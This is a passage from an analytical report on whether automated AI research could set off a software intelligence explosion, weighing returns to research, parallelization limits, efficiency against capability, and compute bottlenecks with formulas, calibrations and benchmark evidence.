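That is roughly a 60% chance of fitting three or more years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of fitting in ten or more. These figures depend little on r. Fitting three years into one requires software to progress six times as fast as it does now, and fitting in ten requires it to progress twenty times as fast. The immediate speed-up alone has about a 60% chance of exceeding sixfold and a 17% chance of exceeding twentyfold, so the one-year probabilities would barely change if the pace stayed constant after the initial jump.

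The feedback loop matters much more over shorter periods. Without any acceleration, there would be a 21% chance of three years' progress within four months, compared with 41% in the simulation, and no chance of ten years' progress in that time. Doubt that r exceeds 1 is therefore mainly a reason to discount the four-month column. The one-year column depends on the immediate speed-up, which is based on a few guesses about how much researchers could do without extra experimental compute.

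Davidson and Houlden's model omits the months needed for retraining, but the results hardly changed when they tested a version in which developers spend part of each software gain on shortening their training runs. In another version, AI takes over research gradually during five years of growing computing power, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. That is partly because they also used higher values of r and placed the limits further away. A power cap would reduce the new hardware available during those five years.

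### How far software could improve

How long any acceleration can last depends on how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden measure this distance by how much more a fixed amount of training compute could achieve, which suits a developer that can't expand its power supply. They use human learning as a halfway mark. A person's brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI system able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns about four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, though they allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

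Davidson and Houlden then list ways in which an ideal learner could beat a person. A human expert spends only part of each day studying relevant material, and carefully prepared material could teach much more per hour. A computer can update a whole network at once, whereas brains must keep their signals local. Teams of AI systems could exchange their internal states without putting them into words. Multiplying the guesses for seven factors gives 4 to 14 further orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to 4 to 10 because some of the factors probably overlap. Adding the gap to human learning gives the range of 6 to 16.

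The largest factor comes from applying Chinchilla scaling, the finding that data should grow in proportion to model size, to the brain. For language models, the best ratio is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. By that standard, it is far too large for the amount of data it receives, and a smaller brain trained on more data could learn as much with up to 100,000 times less computation.

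James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this step. On a Forethought podcast, he and Davidson discussed its odd consequence, an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. The rule describes artificial networks trained on text, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for brains. But removing the factor would change the final range less than one might expect, because the other six still multiply to between three and nine orders of magnitude, so the total would be 5 to 15.

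A more serious weakness is that all seven factors are guesses, so their product is very uncertain. The largest measured gain that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in training a model like GPT-2. Six orders of magnitude is 10,000 times as large. They acknowledge massive uncertainty about the distance to the limits. In their simulation, r also falls faster when the limits are nearer. If only two orders of magnitude remained, r would drop from 1.2 to below 1 after software had improved a little more than twofold.

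### Limits on working in parallel

The growth equation has no upper limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that with enough of them, software could double in five minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this makes the usual case for an explosion incomplete. Duplicating a factory at least doubles its output, but duplicating a research team may only produce a second copy of the same paper, which has no value.

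Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research labour or parallelization technology. The outcome therefore depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research labour, the standard result holds. If it falls behind research labour but improves faster than AI technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves more slowly than AI technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

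Under Trammell's constraint, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r below 1 still rules one out, because the constraint can only make an explosion harder. Past data can't show whether an r above 1 is enough, since human research teams never grew fast enough to test the constraint.

Automated researchers have some advantages over human ones. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from people to AI could produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Trammell also expects individual AI systems to develop better research judgement over time, which would speed up progress without adding more systems. But copies share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein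 and one Bohr.

Coordination can't shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in order. Each step of a training run needs the result of the previous one, so a larger workforce can only start more runs in parallel, and a power cap may prevent even that. Trammell proposes having increasingly large groups of agents work on the GPT-2 speed contest for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Such a test would measure λ, which is currently a guess, and would cost little compared with frontier training.

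### Scepticism about timing

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam concludes that an explosion is not imminent. This conclusion is about timing, so it could be right even if r is well above 1. The condition r > 1 applies only once AI does practically all the research. Until then, human researchers limit how fast E can grow, however good the returns are.

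Chan and colleagues partly agree. They judge that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to set off an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close to that point. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he considers it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. For the past year and a half he has argued that current models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their productivity. How much this weakness matters for AI research depends on how much of the work requires a researcher to learn on the job over weeks or months.

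## Why automated researchers must get cheaper to run as well as more capable

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that can't fully replace one another. For example, excellent debugging doesn't make up for a badly chosen experiment.

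Tadepalli distinguishes capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and it rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that used to need a person. Efficiency is the output AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute, so under a power cap it determines how large the automated workforce can grow. A model that writes better code for the same compute counts as more efficient rather than more capable, because Tadepalli assumes that quality can make up for quantity within a single task.

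### Why neither is enough alone

Suppose that a developer has L human researchers and a fixed amount of inference compute, Z. AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks. On those tasks each unit of compute does the work of ν (nu) researchers, so AI supplies X = ν × Z researcher-equivalents of labour. The developer assigns people and compute so as to make total research output, R, as large as possible. At first that means putting every person on the tasks AI can't do, which gives

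R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily output on one task can replace output on another. Tadepalli keeps it below 1, so the scarcest kind of work limits total output. Once AI can do more than X/(L + X) of the tasks, the developer has to spread its compute over so many tasks that people go back to helping with the automated ones, and R is L + X.

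The table applies the formula with σ set to 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. An output of 1 is what the human researchers would produce without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI only gets cheaper to run, the developer moves along a row. With half of the tasks automated, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output by little more than a third, because people still have to do the other half. If AI only gets more capable, the developer moves down a column. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% adds no output, because the same compute has to cover more tasks and output can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI.

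To make this a feedback loop, Tadepalli ties both kinds of progress to the level of AI technology, A. Efficiency rises in proportion to A^η (eta), and the share of tasks that still need people falls as A^(−μ) (mu). As before, λ sets how much extra parallel effort helps and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With L and Z fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

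and

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1−σ)β) > 1.

Efficiency returns are r from the previous section, applied to running models. Capability returns are the same measure applied to the limit in the table's last column, which is the most that research could produce if AI labour were free. In the long run, the lower of the two determines the pace of progress.

In the short run, one kind of progress can compensate for the other. A developer with 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour would get 36 times as much research by raising the share of tasks it automates from 50% to 90%, even with no gain in efficiency. In a related model by Cunningham and colleagues, inference efficiency forms its own feedback loop, and the loops add together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is accelerating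 at a given moment, while Tadepalli asks whether acceleration can last.

### Time horizons as a measure of capability

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so the share that AI has automated has to be estimated indirectly. Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's tests, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

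Suppose that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, h, and none that is longer. The automated share is then the share of all research hours that people spend on the shorter tasks. Tadepalli assumes that beyond a few hours the rest follows a power law:

share of work left to people ∝ h^(−k).

METR's tasks give a k of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining work. If people still had to do half of the work when the horizon was four hours, they would do 20% at eight hours and 8% at sixteen.

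The evidence for k is thin. METR chose its tasks to test AI, not to represent researchers' daily work. The fit uses only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so a project lasting months is far outside the data. Including tasks that took at least an hour lowers k to 0.52, and each doubling then automates only 30% of the remaining work.

### The calibration

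If research effort and technology have both grown steadily, each kind of returns is a ratio of growth rates:

efficiency returns = g_ν ÷ g_R

capability returns = k × s × g_h ÷ ((1−σ) × g_R).

The table gives Tadepalli's inputs. Growth rates are continuous and annual, so 0.92 means a 2.5-fold gain each year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency (g_ν) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
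| Growth in research staff (g_R) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizons (g_h) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Power-law exponent for task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The factor s removes the part of horizon growth that came from larger training runs. The central values give efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency and capability conditions both held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

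The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, in a model that omits several possible bottlenecks, so it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The figure is sensitive to those ranges because the central estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1. Using only the estimate based on the cost of running models would raise the central estimate to 1.36, and the efficiency condition would hold in roughly three-quarters of draws instead of 56%. Counting experimental compute as a research input alongside staff would lower it to 0.80, and the condition would hold in under a third of draws.

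The efficiency range is probably too narrow as well. Tadepalli averaged the uncertainty within each of four sources but left out the disagreement between them. One source gives a growth rate of 0.09, far below the bottom of the range.

The capability result is more robust. Capability returns are still about 1.4 when either k is 0.52 or σ is zero, with everything else at its central value. They fall to about 0.5 only when both changes apply.

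Efficiency may be the bottleneck in the long run even if it isn't today. A gigawatt can power perhaps 5 million agent-days of work a day. If each were worth a researcher-day on the tasks agents can do, a developer with 5,000 researchers would have 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour. Tadepalli's formula implies that, until AI could do about 94% of tasks, the tasks left to people would then slow research more than any shortage of AI labour. With a tenth of the power, that threshold is 86%. Both thresholds are far above the 26% that Anthropic reported for its own research and development in August.

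Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that the loop sustains itself yet. In their calibration, it would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. That works out to about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate, but the gain per point seems to be rising.

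### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

According to Tadepalli, learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The main evidence for that growth rate is prices. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token of models that reach a fixed benchmark score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. These declines can overstate efficiency gains, because newer models often use more tokens and because prices also fall when chips improve or competition cuts profits.

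Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these effects. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the token price at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025. They excluded any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For openly available models, which carry little profit because any company can run them, it fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the improvement in chip performance per dollar, the fall was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

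The hardware figure hardly affects this result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year, which would leave a 3.1-fold annual fall in cost after adjusting for hardware. The result depends far more on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the hardware-adjusted cost on GPQA Diamond showed no clear fall. The filtered estimate is more relevant because a developer would run the most efficient models available, but the filter may favour models that happen to suit one benchmark.

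Tadepalli gives the 3.2-fold estimate half the weight and splits the rest among three estimates of training efficiency. The lowest, 0.09, comes from the reconstruction by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues and leaves out every innovation whose value grows with scale. That excludes too much under a power cap, because a developer could keep the benefit of those innovations by training at its existing scale. Using their rate for all improvements after the switch to transformers, about 1.5-fold a year, would raise efficiency returns only from 1.07 to 1.12.

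Some of the fall in inference costs may depend on growing training budgets. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a small one on a large model's answers, or on more data than would otherwise be worthwhile, but both methods use more training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Under a power cap, the extra training would use power that could have run agents.

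### Newer models use more tokens

The best models are getting more expensive to use, even though the cost of a fixed level of ability is falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that flagship prices show almost no steady decline because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much on average as others. Agents raise costs further by using more tokens. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes research in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as models that only chatted or reasoned about code.

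The extra tokens don't necessarily make AI less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from completing larger tasks, which take more work. If an eight-hour task costs twice as much as a four-hour task, AI is as efficient as before. The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether AI's cost per hour of human work is rising at the limit of what models can do. If it is, higher spending would explain part of the growth in time horizons. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably has other causes.

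Tadepalli's model can't represent a rising hourly cost, because ν is the same for every task AI can do. If newly automated tasks need more compute per hour of human work than older ones, each gain in capability uses more of a fixed power supply than the model predicts. Trends in the cost of reaching a fixed score can't show whether newer tasks need more compute. As METR (2026) points out, that cost is finite only for AI systems that can reach the score, so there is no earlier cost to compare for a task that older systems always failed.

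However, high initial costs can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If each token also used more energy, energy use fell by a smaller factor than token use. Epoch AI thinks the decline in cost might slow, because very small models may never make good agents and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

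### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. In Tadepalli's equations, AI never does all of the research. If it could, the capability condition would disappear and only efficiency returns would matter. AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also leaves out gains from better chips.

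The equations also leave out training, because they assume a better AI model is available as soon as technology improves, while a real developer has to use power to train it. Developers can also move compute from other uses to automated researchers, which the equations rule out by fixing Z. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth raises output without any gain in efficiency, but it has to stop once agents use most of the available compute.

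The model's most serious omission is experimental compute. In the model, doubling the number of automated researchers can double their output on every task AI can do, even if they have no extra power to test their ideas. Counting experimental compute as an input gives efficiency returns of 0.80. With Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on that input, those returns would fall below 0.3 once its supply stopped growing.

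## Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Automated researchers can propose far more ideas than a fixed power supply lets them test. Many ideas that look good on paper fail when someone trains a model with them, and training takes hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) examines this objection. At first, a larger or cleverer workforce can get more out of each experiment by catching bugs, designing better tests and stopping failing runs early. Once the experiments are as good as they can be, more researchers only lengthen the queue for chips. Progress then slows because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

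### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists describe such limits with a formula that keeps the elasticity of substitution constant:

Y = [ε × K^ρ + (1 − ε) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or automated. All three equal 1 today. The weight on compute, ε, plays the same role as in Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed hardware. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ (rho) is negative.

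In that case, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. With compute fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed ε^(1/ρ). Davidson's example sets ε to 0.5 and ρ to −0.2, which gives a limit of 0.5^−5 = 32. Even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster. The table applies the formula to other values of ρ, with ε still at 0.5.

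| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

When ρ is zero, the formula becomes L^(1−ε) × K^ε, the expression Ho and Whitfill used. Fixed compute then weakens the feedback loop but does not cap the pace.

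The value of −0.4 for ρ comes from US manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. Epoch AI has used that figure to argue that a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2-fold and 100-fold.

Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide to AI research. They often cover only a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour by a thousand or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Estimates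 over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year, despite the bottleneck. The estimate of ρ depends heavily on Davidson's judgement that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible and one below thirtyfold is doubtful. That judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help, so it is hard to check.

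Davidson also expects the difference between −0.2 and 0 to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, the results for the two values already differ threefold after labour grows a thousandfold, an increase that a gigawatt of agents might provide for a large developer.

One of Davidson's arguments fails under a power cap. He points out that enough AI researchers could, in principle, replace experiments by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. But a language model performs billions of operations to write a single token, so simulating an experiment this way would use vastly more power than running it.

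### How today's balance changes the ceiling

The ceiling depends heavily on ε as well as ρ. Setting ε to 0.5 assumes that extra labour and extra compute are equally valuable today. With ρ still at −0.2, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute would lower the ceiling from 32-fold to 7.6-fold, while a weight of one-third would raise it to 243-fold.

Critics of the formula object that today's balance of hardware and researchers is an arbitrary starting point. If a company had OpenAI's hardware but only one, rather slow, researcher, the same formula with the same weights would imply that no workforce, however large, could make it more than 32 times faster. OpenAI's actual staff surely already do better than that. The formula also treats the two inputs alike, so a company in 2012 could have concluded that unlimited hardware would hardly help. Since then, experimental compute has grown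 by roughly eight orders of magnitude and research labour by perhaps three or four, and both are still useful.

Davidson responds that we can observe today's balance between labour and compute. AI companies pay very high salaries for talented people, and those people ask for more compute, so more of either would still be useful. This deals with the case of the imaginary company, where extra compute would be worth almost nothing, but it doesn't explain the historical record. If labour and compute were strong complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share grew.

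The record is easier to explain if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown about as fast as the supply of compute, or faster, so the number of such experiments has hardly risen. The dispute is then about whether K should count operations or large experiments.

### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also worked out what the elasticity would imply once AI could fully replace human researchers on fixed hardware. With λ and β as in the growth equation, an explosion requires

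- λ > β if the elasticity is above 1, which is the usual condition r > 1,
- (1 − ε) × λ > β if it is exactly 1, and
- β < 0 if it is below 1.

A negative β means that ideas get easier to find, so even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

To estimate the elasticity, they assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute for their research. In that case,

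ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant,

where σ is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

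An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff increases its research compute a hundredfold. Operations per researcher have risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in their relative price, so σ is 2. But if the company's largest training run has also grown a hundredfold, the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to a salary. Measured in these experiments, σ is 0, because the number per researcher hasn't changed despite the price rise.

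The data cannot show which version is right, and the result near zero partly follows from an assumption used to construct them. Whitfill and Wu took a reported one-to-three ratio of research to training compute for OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. That keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Many of the wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

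| Data used | σ, counting operations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But in the last row, the estimate based on operations drops below 1, where labour and compute become complements, and with a standard error of 0.10 it could be exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the version with near-frontier experiments. If operations were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate unchanged, but the adjustment reversed it. Both versions may be wrong, though, which weakens this argument. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call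 the findings inconclusive.

### Learning from small runs

If small experiments can replace large ones, a power cap matters much less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these do need many chips for a short time.

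The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. The 1 GW site described earlier, at 2.7 × 10^21 useful operations per second, could do them in 15 milliseconds. Compute requirements are rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirement for improvements that need training runs will be 10^24 operations by 2028. The same site could do that many operations in about six minutes, or over 200 times a day.

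These numbers are too incomplete to show that a power cap would be harmless. Barnett counted only the experiments in papers that introduced successful ideas, which leaves out failures, the earlier research behind those ideas and most of the later tests at larger scale. The catalogue also excludes the largest developers' private methods.

Leaving out later tests matters most if important methods show their value only at scale. The transformer is a mildly encouraging case, because researchers found it in small experiments even though most of its advantage appeared later. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted a scaling rule which implies that its advantage over LSTMs was already about 20-fold in runs of 10^19 operations. Researchers can find a method like that by testing it at several small sizes and checking whether its lead widens.

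Small runs would miss a method that beats existing ones only at large scale. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that some new algorithms work in large runs but not in small ones, and they were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because researchers who test only at small scale discard them.

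Under a strict power cap, the largest runs could grow only as fast as computation per watt, unless developers let them take longer or gave them a larger share of the power. The number of near-frontier experiments would therefore stay roughly constant instead of shrinking.

### Making each experiment cheaper

Software progress can also increase the number of experiments. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, a developer can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. The original objection depends on experiments being an essential input that stays fixed, but in this case experiments and thinking both grow.

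Suppose that doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments. Total research input then doubles, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. The condition for acceleration is again r > 1, without Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction for fixed compute. But the same improvements are unlikely to help both inputs equally, because experiments are largely training runs, while automated researchers run on inference. If labour and experiments are complements, the one that improves more slowly limits the pace of progress.

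This is the strongest of the replies, but it depends on what researchers need to learn. Although more efficient software reduces the compute needed to reproduce last year's best model, testing how a new method behaves in a run of 10^24 operations always takes 10^24 operations. The reply therefore holds for methods that help about as much at any scale, as most improvements since the transformer seem to, but not for methods whose value appears only in large runs.

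Forethought answers that progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments. The lack of a slowdown is weak evidence, because part of the measured progress depended on training runs getting larger.

Davidson finally replies that developers need only one workable route to better AI, and some routes use few large experiments. Developers could improve the tools and instructions around an existing model, or train it on its own successful attempts. These routes would remain available even if new architectures required huge experiments, although they may run out of gains sooner.

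### Predicting results instead of running tests

A researcher who could predict every result would need no experiments. In 2025, language models were nowhere near this. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that was right 63.6% of the time when it predicted which of two research ideas performed better. Leading models without special training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance.

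Newer models have some useful intuition about how experiments will turn out. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 changes that AI models had proposed to working programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Five models saw each change, the code and the current score, and predicted the new score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction of the score change right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained 49% of the variance.

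If results follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest gives on average √R² times the gain from the best idea, or 70% for Opus 5.5. With a hundred ideas, testing only the model's top-ranked idea would be worth as much as testing about 16 chosen at random and keeping the best. The saving would be smaller in practice, because human researchers don't choose at random either. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another.

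Prediction would help least with methods that matter only at scale. The competitions involved small training runs, and a model that has learned from small runs will probably miss effects that don't show up in them. All five models also underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Such predictions can help developers decide what to test first, but they are least reliable about the size of the rare breakthroughs that matter most.

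### Choosing experiments better than people do

The best direct evidence that thinking can save compute comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures "experimental taste", the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. The benchmark has eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI coder, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100.

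Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task. The experts had the same coder and budget but could not use AI to plan experiments. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best experts. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

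In the formula, taste acts like extra compute, so a taste multiplier of 2.3 raises a 32-fold ceiling to about 74-fold. If taste keeps improving, effective experimental compute grows even when the hardware doesn't. But the multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a human score, and the final scores differ much less. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5's improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14% larger than the best experts', and the best models' performance on this measure has doubled only every 14.6 months. The 40 hours also don't account for the power the model uses to think, and longer thinking seems to raise the multiplier.

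Results on these tasks are also much easier to measure than those of most research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated experiments to check their results, which would waste a lot of power if large runs were based on false leads.

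None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent any methods either, so this may be due to the tasks as much as the models. The benchmark therefore compares how well people and AI combine and adapt known methods.

It gives no direct evidence about methods that need large runs. Forty hours on an H100 allow at most about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, some 700,000 times fewer than a recent leading training run. Good taste should be especially valuable when a developer can run only a few large tests, since each bad choice wastes a larger share of them. But nobody has shown that taste learned on one chip carries over to large runs.

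### Measuring the elasticity directly

A company could measure the elasticity by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would avoid the main weakness of the spending data, that companies choose both inputs themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

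The survey could show today's balance between labour and compute, which has a large effect on the ceiling, but not the elasticity. With ε at 0.5, doubling labour alone raises the pace by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 40% if it is −0.2, a difference no manager could judge. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise the pace tenfold in the first case and sixfold in the second, which is a clear difference, but only AI labour can vary that much within one experiment.

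Trammell has proposed a test in which growing groups of agents work on the GPT-2 speed contest. It could be extended by running groups of one, ten, a hundred and a thousand agents, and testing each size with several different amounts of compute for experiments. The results would show how far extra thinking makes up for missing compute on small models.

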